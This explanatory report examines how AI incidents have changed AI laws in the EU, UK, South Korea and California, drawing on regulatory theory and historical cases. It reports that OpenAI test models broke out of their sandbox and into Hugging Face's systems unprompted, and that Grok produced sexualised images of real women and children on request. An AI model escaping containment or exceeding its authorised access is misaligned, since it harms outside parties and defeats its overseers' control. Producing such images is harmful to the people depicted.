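# How AI incidents change laws already passed: the EU, the UK, South Korea and the US states

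## Background: the laws, the incidents and the ways a passed law can change

Between 2023 and 2025, the European Union, South Korea and several US states passed the first general laws on artificial intelligence. In the same period, the United Kingdom passed a general online safety law that also covers some AI services. AI systems then caused harm, or acted outside the limits set for them, in ways those laws did not provide for. Governments' reactions varied widely from case to case.

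Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X got Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexual images. Within seven months the EU had amended its AI Act to ban AI systems that make such images without consent. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California already had a law on the most capable AI models, with a duty to report dangerous events to the state, but OpenAI may not have had to report this one. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED, in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, said without qualification that the law did not require a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), who examined the statute's wording in *When Reporting an AI Security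 Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded only that it "arguably" did not.

### Incidents, near misses and changes to a law

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use caused harm, or in which the system broke a boundary set by its makers or operators. A near miss is an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not. The Hugging Face breach fits that description. The models found and exploited an unknown software flaw without anyone telling them to. This harmed an outside company, but Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited and mention no physical injury. KQED reported that OpenAI had disclosed a milder case the day before it explained the breach. In that case, another unreleased model had left its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

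Statutes use narrower terms. California's law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", and the EU AI Act requires providers to report a "serious incident". Both terms mostly cover harm that has already happened, so they exclude many near misses.

An incident can also have several dates. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, dates the Hugging Face breach to 11 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models were responsible. Lawmakers can only respond to what they know about, so the later dates often matter more for legal purposes.

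A post-enactment change is any change to what a law requires, or to how authorities enforce it, after the legislature has passed it. Such a change can tighten the law, loosen it, or do both. The EU's amendment of July 2026 added the ban on sexual images and also postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, by 16 months for some and 12 months for others, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amended Act.

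### How a passed law can change

The most direct way to change a passed law is for the legislature to amend it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, one on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and one on systems that make child sexual abuse material. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), called the regulation the first formal set of amendments since the Act's adoption.

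Lawmakers can also leave the first law unchanged and legislate separately. In September 2024, for example, South Korea's National Assembly amended the country's statute on sexual violence to make it a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes (realistic AI-made images of real people). Bills on AI were still in committee at the time.

In other cases the rule has been passed but is not yet in force. British statutes commonly let ministers choose when a section takes effect. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 contained an offence of creating intimate images of an adult without consent, and ministers brought it into force in February 2026, after the Grok images.

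Delegated power is authority that a statute gives to ministers or agencies to make further binding rules. Under the AI Act, for example, the European Commission can add new uses to the list of high-risk systems without a new law. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object, and they can extend this by another three. Either body can also revoke the power. Article 5, which contains the Act's bans, is not on the European Union's list of articles under which the Commission may act, so a new ban needs a full amendment, even in urgent cases.

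California gave its officials less power to change the law. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to review key definitions in the frontier law every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend whether to update them. Any change still needs a vote of the legislature.

An executive order is quicker, since a governor or president can sign one alone, but it binds mainly the government's own agencies. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September, set deadlines for agencies to carry out recent AI laws. It also requested advice on four possible amendments, including a wider definition of "critical safety incident". The order did not change that definition, and it disclaims any right that a person could enforce in court.

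Regulators can act in two ways without any new legal text. They can publish guidance on how they read the existing law, as Ofcom, the British communications regulator, did in November 2024 with an open letter on how the Online Safety Act applies to generative AI and chatbots. The second way is an enforcement shift, a change in what regulators or prosecutors pursue. In January 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of xAI over the Grok images under laws already in force. Guidance and enforcement shifts are fast, but they cannot create a duty that the legislature never wrote, and a new office-holder can drop either one.

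### The laws before the incidents

The EU AI Act is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August that year. It sorts AI systems by risk. Article 5 prohibits a short list of practices, such as social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or border control, must meet detailed requirements before selling them. Some other systems carry only transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes, and most carry no duties. General-purpose models have a separate set of rules. The Act applies in stages, starting with the prohibitions in February 2025. Article 5 then listed eight practices, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, and none of them dealt with sexual images. The Act did require the Commission to keep the list under review.

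The United Kingdom had no general AI law. Its nearest equivalent was the Online Safety Act 2023, which puts duties on search services and on user-to-user services, where people can see what other users post or share. Providers must assess the risk of illegal content, remove it when they learn of it, and protect children from some material that is legal for adults. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The main duties took effect only in 2025. Because Parliament designed the Act around shared content and search, it covered an image that Grok made and posted on X but did not clearly cover a private conversation between one person and a chatbot.

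South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and the Act took effect on 22 January 2026. *AI Basic Act* (2026), by an OECD analyst, traces the law to a first bill in July 2020 and counts 19 bills that the Assembly merged with support from both main parties. Much of the Act promotes the industry through research funding, data centres and help for small firms. It also gives a legal basis to a national AI committee and an AI Safety Institute, and sets transparency and safety duties for high-risk and generative AI. The Grok images spread a year after legislators had finished the text and about three weeks before the Act took effect.

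The United States has no general federal AI statute, so states have passed their own laws. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first bill on frontier models, the most capable AI models. On 29 September 2025 he signed a milder one, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if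 lives are in immediate danger. The law exempts these reports from the state's public records act, so the public does not see them.

The California Legislature had considered the kind of event that happened in July 2026, listing AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the risks of advanced systems in its findings for SB 53. The difficulty was how much harm or danger an event had to involve before a developer must report it. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as SB 53, as Arnold and Llerena point out, so all three laws share any gap in the definition.

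These frontier laws cover catastrophic risk, while everyday harm falls under other statutes. In October 2025, California passed a separate law on companion chatbots, which people use for an ongoing personal relationship. State attorneys general can also bring cases under general consumer protection law.

### The order of events

Most of the changes in the table below followed an incident and seem to respond to it. The last entries for California are based on two sources. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents recommendations, not law, and *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports on an order that the governor was still planning.

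| Date | Place | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | South Korea | Sexual deepfakes of students and teachers spread on Telegram | Incident |
| September 2024 | South Korea | National Assembly makes possessing or watching sexual deepfakes a crime | New offence in another statute |
| October 2024 | US | A Florida mother sues the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide | Incident (lawsuit) |
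| November 2024 | UK | Ofcom explains how the Online Safety Act applies to chatbots | Guidance |
| August 2025 | US | Parents of a 16-year-old sue OpenAI after his suicide | Incident (lawsuit) |
| October 2025 | California | Newsom signs SB 243 on companion chatbots | New statute |
| 19 November 2025 | EU | Commission proposes changes to the AI Act, with no ban on sexual images | Proposal |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | All four places | Grok makes sexual images of real people | Incident |
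| January 2026 | UK, California | Ofcom investigates X; California's attorney general investigates xAI | Enforcement shift |
| February 2026 | UK | Ministers bring the offence of creating intimate images into force | Dormant provision |
| March 2026 | EU | Council and Parliament each add a ban to their negotiating positions | Proposal |
| 11 July 2026 | US | OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | Incident |
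| 27 July 2026 | EU | The amended AI Act enters into force | Amendment |
| September 2026 | California | Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405 on independent verifiers and auditors of AI | New statutes |
| 18 September 2026 | California | Newsom orders advice on amending the state's AI safety laws | Executive order |
| 18 November 2026 | California | The state publishes recommendations, including a power to order emergency shutdowns | Proposal |
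| 2 December 2026 | EU | The new bans start to apply | Amendment takes effect |
| Early December 2026 | California | Newsom plans an order to speed up AI safety laws that have not yet passed | Planned executive order |

A legal change that follows an incident was not necessarily caused by it. SB 813 and AB 1405 are the clearest example. Newsom signed them less than two months after the Hugging Face breach became public, but their sponsors had introduced both bills in early 2025. The breach may have helped the bills become law, or they might have become law anyway.

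The parts of the EU amendment have different histories, so their causes have to be considered separately. The Commission published the wider package on 19 November 2025, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case. The Grok images came later, so they cannot explain why the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk duties. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, compares the final text with the earlier positions and shows that the ban was not in the proposal; the Council and the Parliament both added one in March 2026. Grok is the obvious candidate for what changed their minds over the winter, but the European Union did not name it in the official reasons. It cited the "widespread use" of AI systems that make such material and the spread of "nudification" applications.

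In California, the incidents explain the timing of the September order better than they explain its content. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, including a "kill switch" for shutting down a dangerous model. The order cites recent cases of AI agents hacking other companies as background. This is good evidence of how Newsom justified the order but weaker evidence of why he issued it, since Wolffe also describes rising public fear of AI companies.

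A table like this one also makes governments look more responsive than they were, because incidents that changed nothing tend to be left out. In early December 2026, SB 53 still defined a critical safety incident exactly as it had when Newsom signed it. Drafts from before and after an incident are better evidence of its influence than dates are, and so is a close match between a new rule and what went wrong. The Grok images allow a further check because people in all four places could see them in the same weeks. Where the responses differed, the difference must be partly due to something other than the incident, such as the powers officials already had or the bills already in progress.

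## Three views of what incidents do to law

Scholars of regulation have long asked whether an incident or something else explains a change in the law. The historian Edward Balleisen recalled in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (2014) that governments wrote workplace safety rules after mining accidents in the nineteenth century and public health rules after cholera epidemics. Carpenter and Sin, in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), called it a "commonplace assertion" that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals, but complained that scholars had hardly tested it.

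There are three competing explanations of how incidents change law. On the correction view, an incident reveals a gap in the law and lawmakers close it. On the distortion view, a vivid incident leads lawmakers to focus more on harms that people can easily picture and less on larger ones. On the occasion view, an incident mainly gives people who already wanted a measure the chance to pass it. A single statute can support all three views, because its sections may have different origins.

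### The correction view

The political scientist Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), developed a theory of how disasters change policy by comparing earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He called them focusing events, meaning sudden, rare events that cause harm or suggest that greater harm may follow. The harm is concentrated in a particular place or group, and the public learns of the event at the same time as officials, so nobody in government or industry can shape the story first. Strictly, Birkland's definition covers "potential" focusing events, because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract.

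In the theory's original form, reform begins when an event does visible harm and puts officials under pressure to respond. They investigate the causes, identify where existing policy failed, and change it there to prevent a repeat. The lesson may be about a particular policy instrument, such as whether an inspection rule works, or about something more basic, as when a tanker spill in Alaska leads people to ask whether anyone should drill for oil there at all.

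The American drug law of 1938 is probably the best historical example. Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, nobody had to test a drug for safety before selling it. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and in September it sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) points out that a few animal tests, or a look at the published research, would have shown that the solvent was poisonous. The elixir killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

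The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put almost its entire field force of 239 inspectors and chemists on the search for the remaining bottles. It had the legal power to seize them only because the label was false. "Elixir" implied an alcoholic solution, and the product contained no alcohol. Ballentine noted that the FDA would have had no case if the company had called it a "solution".

Congress closed this gap the following year. David Cavers, a law professor who helped write the first version of the bill in 1933, published a history of it, *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, within months of its passage. He called the deaths "directly responsible" for a new section on drug approval. The section required manufacturers to apply to the government before selling a new drug and to submit safety test reports, a list of ingredients and a description of how they made the drug. The government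 could refuse if the tests were inadequate or did not show the drug to be safe. If it did not object, the application normally took effect after 60 days. Earlier versions of the bill had no such requirement, and Cavers thought it "quite possible" that the disaster would have happened even if Congress had already passed one of them.

Congress had been considering the rest of the bill for more than four years when the deaths occurred, and Cavers saw little reason at any stage to doubt that some new law would pass. *Part II*, the FDA's own history, credits the public outcry with both reshaping the drug provisions and pushing the stalled bill through Congress. The second claim fits poorly with Cavers's account, in which the public knew almost nothing about the bill. He blamed newspapers and magazines, which he thought had ignored it partly to protect their advertising revenue.

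The bill's opponents also kept winning some disputes after the deaths. In March 1938 Congress strengthened the Federal Trade Commission's control of drug advertising, which ended the sponsors' long effort to give that power to the FDA. Apple growers, who disliked limits on pesticide residues, persuaded a House committee to let any federal district court block the FDA's regulations. The deaths led to changes where the law had failed, but did much less to help the sponsors win other disputes. This is good evidence for a narrow form of the correction view.

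Birkland later came to think that such learning was less common than he had assumed. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), he described his original theory as "rather mechanistic" and "at best incomplete". One problem is that an event can attract enormous attention even when specialists learn nothing new from it. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, aviation experts already knew that airport screening was lax and that an attacker could rush the cockpit. The laws that followed dealt with screening and cockpit doors, but they also included a wide range of older ideas about aviation security.

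People may also disagree about what caused an incident. After two students shot dead 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999, politicians and journalists blamed guns, video games, music, lax parenting and poor funding for school programmes. Congress settled on harsher penalties and more money for school security and violence prevention. Birkland attributed this choice largely to limits on what Congress could do. The federal government does not run schools, the constitution limits its control over entertainment, and the gun lobby blocked stricter gun laws.

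An industry can present an accident as a success. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 did no visible damage and, by all accounts, killed no one. The nuclear industry told Congress that its backup systems had worked. The Exxon Valdez tanker spill in 1989, by contrast, covered birds, sea mammals and beaches in oil. According to the publisher's summary of Birkland's *After Disaster*, public anger at the spill ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation.

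These cases suggest that lawmakers learn most readily when the harm is visible, the cause is hard to dispute and the legislature has a suitable power. The sulfanilamide deaths met all three conditions. Doctors could trace the deaths to one product and one solvent, and Congress had a drug bill open for amendment.

*Policy Shock*, a comparative study of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, looked at a wider set of countries. It described responses ranging from cosmetic measures that hid how little had changed to tighter standards and reorganised institutions. In the book's closing chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) explained that they had mostly chosen cases in which some regulatory change followed, so the study is more useful for seeing what form a response takes than for estimating how often a crisis produces one. They gave mass shootings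 in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as possible examples of crises without significant change. The Acid Rain Program of 1990, by contrast, came about without a crisis.

In his 2014 presentation of the project, Balleisen listed what separates significant change from cosmetic change. The first factor is how much the government had already invested in reforms that others had blocked. Other factors include severe harm, clear villains and victims, a persuasive story and a run of similar events. People must also feel that the crisis could happen to them, perhaps because they rely on similar technology. Existing proposals are central to the occasion view and persuasive stories to the distortion view, so the findings do not support the correction view alone.

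Balleisen also observed that regulatory change after a crisis often takes a decade or more, because causes are hard to establish and policies hard to design. If that is right, a law that changes within months probably draws on ideas worked out beforehand. He raised the option of a permanent body to investigate crises, like the US National Transportation Safety Board. Such a body would have the independence and time to find causes before lawmakers choose a remedy.

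### The distortion view

People tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily recall an example of it, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) argued that this heuristic can combine with social pressure to produce an "availability cascade", in which a belief spreads because people keep hearing it.

A cascade usually starts with a striking case. Most people know little about the risk involved, so they take other people's alarm as evidence of danger. Their own alarm then becomes evidence for the next person. Some doubters keep quiet because questioning the danger makes them look callous or foolish. With the doubters silent, people bring up the case more often, so it becomes easier to recall and the risk seems even larger. Politicians then face what looks like a nearly unanimous demand for action,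 and they legislate.

Cascades can form even when everyone involved is reasonable and honest. Kuran and Sunstein stressed that it is reasonable for a person with little information to rely on what others seem to believe. They called activists, companies and officials who try to start cascades "availability entrepreneurs", and thought that many, perhaps most, of them believed their own warnings. But in a cascade, the strength of public demand is no longer a reliable measure of the danger. The same facts can lead to panic or indifference depending on how the first reports describe them.

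Their main example was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside an old chemical dump. Residents began to fear for their health in the late 1970s, and one of them, Lois Gibbs, organised a campaign that drew national coverage. President Carter declared an emergency, the authorities moved hundreds of families away, and in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste sites. The law called for $1.6 billion in spending over five years, and by 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion. Later studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents, and Kuran and Sunstein concluded that nobody had proved that the site ever posed a significant risk. They also report that the Environmental Protection Agency had been drafting a law on waste sites before the news coverage began in 1978, so Love Canal gives some support to the occasion view too.

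If cascades determine which risks governments regulate, the results should be uneven, and Kuran and Sunstein offered figures to show that they are. Rules on steering columns and space heaters cost about $100,000 for each life saved, while rules on some carcinogens cost well over $10 million. Critics have disputed figures of this kind. The unevenness can also last, because once a belief about a risk becomes conventional wisdom, anyone who challenges it faces social disapproval, so the law may stay in force after evidence has discredited it. That is one argument for sunset clauses, under which a law lapses unless the legislature renews it.

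Kuran and Sunstein thought that some cascades could do good, because campaigns can overcome public apathy about a real problem. They cited the American civil rights struggle as a movement that had involved cascades. To help institutions check the facts before acting, they wanted scientific peer review, cost-benefit analysis and more protection for civil servants from sudden public demands. A law that follows a burst of publicity may therefore be a good one, but the publicity is not evidence that it is.

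Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 is a standard example of lawmaking in the heat of such a moment. On 18 May 1991 a pit bull terrier savaged a six-year-old girl, one of a series of dog attacks that year. The home secretary, Kenneth Baker, promised to rid the country of the menace. The House of Commons passed the bill in a single day, and it became law on 25 July, less than ten weeks after the attack.

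Section 1 of the Act bans the breeding, sale, gift or exchange of four types of dog: the pit bull terrier, the Japanese Tosa, the Dogo Argentino and the Fila Brasileiro. The RSPCA, an animal charity that campaigns against the ban, describes it as one of the first laws in the world to single out particular breeds. According to the RSPCA's *Breed Specific Legislation*, the ban was meant to improve public safety by reducing dog bites.

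Dog bites do not seem to have fallen since the Dangerous Dogs Act. A 2023 position paper by the British Veterinary Association (BVA) cited a review that found no significant reduction five years after the Act. Vet Times' *New report slams Dangerous Dogs Act* reported that hospital admissions for dog bites in England rose by 76% between March 2005 and February 2015, from 4,110 to 7,227. From 1998 to 2018, the admission rate for adults tripled, according to a study the BVA cited. When a House of Commons committee asked how well the breed ban had protected the public, one expert, Dr Casey, said there was no evidence of any effect.

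The figures are weaker evidence against the ban than its critics suggest. Hospital admissions include bites by every kind of dog, most of which Parliament never banned, and they can rise because there are more dogs or because hospitals admit more patients. The ban could have prevented some of the worst attacks even if total admissions rose.

The figures on deaths have a similar problem. The RSPCA counted 48 people who died in incidents with dogs between 1989 and 2017. Of the 62 dogs involved, 53 were of types that were not on the banned list. The other nine were of banned types, which the Act was meant to make rare. Nobody can tell from these figures whether pit bulls are more dangerous than other dogs without knowing how many pit bulls there were. Rebecca Brown also pointed out on Oxford University's practical ethics blog that comparing a pit bull's bite with a toy poodle's doesn't require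 a randomised trial.

The Act also has a broader rule, section 3, which makes it an offence to let a dog of any breed get dangerously out of control in certain places. Later amendments widened it. Brown quoted an RSPCA figure that only 8% of cases of dogs dangerously out of control involved banned breeds. The Act is known for the ban, but the general offence covers much more of the problem.

The case for distortion is therefore strong on the ban's scope, because Parliament wrote it around the type of dog in the news, while most dangerous incidents involved other dogs. It is much less clear whether the ban also failed to prevent the rare attacks it was aimed at. A parliamentary committee recommended a full review of the law in 2018, but the breed list stayed in place. In 2023, after another series of attacks, ministers used their power under the Act to ban another type, the XL Bully.

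### The occasion view

The theory behind the occasion view comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist, who interviewed people working on health and transport policy for his book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He wanted to know why governments take up some ideas at a given moment and ignore others. He concluded that three things, which he called streams, develop largely independently.

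The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to think need action. The policy stream consists of proposals specialists have worked out, often years before anyone asks for them. The politics stream includes the public mood and who holds office. When a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, a policy window opens, and for a short time the law can change. Indicators such as a rising crime rate can open a window, but officials often overlook them. *During Disaster* (2021) quotes Kingdon's view that problems "need a little push", which a disaster can provide.

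Someone still has to connect the problem with a proposal. Kingdon called people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They already have a measure they want to pass before an incident happens, and afterwards they argue that it would have prevented the incident or reduced the harm. Attention fades and the drawbacks of acting become clearer over time, so they have to move quickly, while their opponents only need to wait. Birkland gave the example of the National Rifle Association, which responds to school shootings by warning against hasty decisions and against exploiting a tragedy.

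The USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the attacks of September 2001, fits this description closely. According to Birkland, the political right had wanted many of its provisions, perhaps most, before the attacks. The official commission on the attacks, the main inquiry into their causes, did not publish its final report until 2004, well after Congress had chosen much of its remedy.

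Officials can be policy entrepreneurs too. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA in 1937, had helped draft the stalled drug bill and used the sulfanilamide deaths to argue for a comprehensive new law. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, Reason's review of Daniel Carpenter's history of the agency, credits Carpenter with documenting how FDA officials exploited opportunities to expand their influence.

The next major American drug law, the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962, illustrates this view. Doctors in Europe and Australia had prescribed the sedative thalidomide widely in the late 1950s, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The United States largely avoided this harm. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly asked the company seeking to sell the drug for more evidence of its safety, and the agency never approved it in those years. Ballentine credited the new-drug section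 of the 1938 Act with preventing an American disaster.

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began investigating the drug industry in 1959, with high prices among his main concerns. His bill was making little progress when the news about thalidomide broke in the United States in the summer of 1962. Congress passed an amended version that October. Its best-known change required companies to provide evidence that a drug works.

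Thalidomide worked as a sedative, but it caused birth defects. A company could have shown that the drug was effective without learning anything about those defects, so the efficacy requirement did not address what had gone wrong. Its supporters had wanted the requirement before most Americans had heard of thalidomide.

Other parts of the 1962 law match the incident better. Under the 1938 Act, a new drug could go on sale unless the government objected in time. Congress now required the FDA to approve the drug first. Congress also required researchers, with some exceptions, to get consent from people who took experimental drugs. This addressed a failing in the thalidomide case, where the company had supplied the drug to more than a thousand American doctors for what it called testing.

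A defender of the correction view could add that safety and efficacy are hard to separate, since a regulator cannot decide whether a drug's risks are acceptable without knowing whether it works. This is a fair defence of the rule, but it does not explain why Congress adopted it in 1962. Kefauver's experience also shows that an incident is a limited occasion for passing laws. He hoped to lower prices by making companies license their patents to competitors, but this was hard to present as a response to birth defects, and it did not become law.

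Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) notes that Kingdon's theory has trouble explaining why policy often stays the same for long periods. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones attributed this stability to "policy monopolies", in which one group controls how people define an issue and who takes part in decisions about it. Even if a good proposal is ready, an incident may then change nothing unless it breaks that group's control.

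The occasion view can also be too easy to confirm. Almost every measure resembles something somebody once proposed, so an earlier idea proves little by itself. The view is informative only when a specific text existed before the incident and lawmakers then passed much the same text. Even then, saying that "only the timing changed" can be misleading, because the bill might never have passed without the incident.

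### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions. For each one, a different observation would favour each view.

| Question | Would favour the correction view | Would favour the distortion view | Would favour the occasion view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the incident change the content of the law or only its date? | A provision that appears in no earlier draft and deals with the failure | A new provision that copies the details of the publicised case | Text from before the incident, passed sooner |
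| Does the new rule reach the cause? | The rule would have prevented the incident or limited it | The rule covers the famous example but leaves out commoner sources of the same harm | The rule deals with a different problem that its sponsors cared about |
| Does change follow harm or publicity? | Serious harm leads to change even with little coverage | Heavy coverage leads to change even when the harm is small | Change comes where a proposal was ready, whatever the harm or coverage |
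| Do lessons from small failures carry over to large ones? | A rule made after a small failure later prevents a larger one | Effort goes into the small, vivid harm while the larger risk waits | Large risks get a rule only if someone had already drafted one |

On the first question, the drafts of the 1938 Act support the correction view, since drafters added the new-drug section only after the deaths, while the 1962 efficacy rule supports the occasion view.

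Whether a rule addresses the cause of an incident depends partly on how broadly lawmakers describe that cause. After the diethylene glycol poisonings of 1937, Congress blamed the absence of safety testing and wrote a rule that covered every new drug, though it could have just banned diethylene glycol as a solvent. The British Parliament chose a narrower rule when it banned fighting breeds instead of relying on general duties for all dog owners. A narrow rule may fully prevent a repeat of the original incident but leave most of the danger in place.

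The effects of harm and publicity are difficult to separate because the two usually rise together. The most useful comparisons are between incidents that did similar harm but received very different coverage. Near misses also help. Three Mile Island was famous although it did no visible damage, so harm alone cannot explain its effects on policy. The number of incidents may matter too, since Birkland suggested that events may stop attracting attention once they become frequent.

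There is little evidence on the last question. The 1938 Act is the best example of learning from small failures, if Ballentine is right that a rule Congress made after about a hundred deaths protected thousands of children from harm 25 years later. She was writing for the FDA's own magazine, which had reason to tell the story that way, but the mechanism is plausible. Both drugs were dangerous for reasons their makers had not properly investigated, and the 1938 rule let an official demand evidence before such drugs could be sold. Supporters of the anticipation view, who want rules for severe AI failures in place before the first one occurs, doubt that small AI incidents will resemble large ones so closely.

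## The European Union: the Grok images and the new ban in the AI Act

### What Grok did on X

Anyone on X could reply to a stranger's photograph, tag the Grok account and ask it to change the picture. Grok then posted the result in the same thread, where the stranger and everyone else could see it. Simple, direct requests were enough, and users did not have to get around any safeguards, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics.

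In August 2025 xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's separate website, and requests on X to undress people grew through December. On 29 December X added a feature that let users alter real photographs, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Two days later Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and demand rose sharply. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), in The New York Times, reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

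Some of the people in the pictures were teenagers who had posted photographs of themselves with a harmless request, such as to appear as a ballerina. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the first AI Forensics study of the images, found that other users then asked for the same girl in a bikini and in sexual poses, and that Grok complied each time.

### How many images, and of whom

Besides Bouchaud and The New York Times, at least two others estimated how many of the images were sexual: the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, whose count appeared in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit.

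| Who | Images examined | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | An AI model classified each image; a manual check of 100 agreed | 53% showed people in minimal attire, 81% of them women; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |
| Oh, in Bloomberg Law | Grok's posts over 24 hours in early January | Hourly count | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour |
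| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | One AI model looked for women and another for sexual content; reporters checked a selection | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | AI-assisted classification, scaled up to 4.6 million images | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million, including about 23,000 of children |

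The two large totals differ partly because the CCDH counted men and children as well as women. It also classed any image of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexual. Neither total is a count of victims. The CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the requests, or determine who had consented, according to Particle News' *Report says Grok flooded X with 3 million sexualized images*. A much smaller study by a Trinity College Dublin researcher, reported by The Guardian, is better evidence on consent. Nearly three-quarters of the roughly 500 posts it covered were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added.

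The figure for children is the least certain. The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, and sampling error alone means the total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Bouchaud found 30 images of girls and young women in minimal attire among 20,000, less than a third of the CCDH's rate, though on slightly earlier dates. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, wrote that there were "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. But 23,000 is the middle of the estimated range, and the CCDH's category is wider than the legal category. All the studies agree that Grok made sexual images on a huge scale, mostly of women, and that some showed children.

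### The restrictions and the national blocks

X first responded, on 8 or 9 January, by limiting image generation on the platform to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but AI Forensics objected that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". Verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards.

In mid-January X went further, announcing that nobody could use the Grok account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics found that by then the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%. Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis afterwards but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

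These limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where people could make sexual images in private and the images were more explicit. AI Forensics analysed about 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. On 20 January it reported that Grok could still make sexualised images of individuals.

Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok by 12 January. According to the incident summary in the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026), governments lifted some of the bans after the company introduced safety measures. Blocking is a crude remedy because it also prevents every lawful use, but it applied to the tool itself, which no EU law in force at the time banned.

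### How a simplification package acquired a ban

In January a Commission spokesperson called the images "clearly illegal", according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. The illegality of the images did not make it illegal to offer the system that produced them. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. It therefore applied to Grok's account on X, but AI Forensics pointed out that it did not apply to Grok's own website and apps. xAI had signed the safety chapter of an EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which lists sexual abuse images among the risks to identify, but the code is voluntary.

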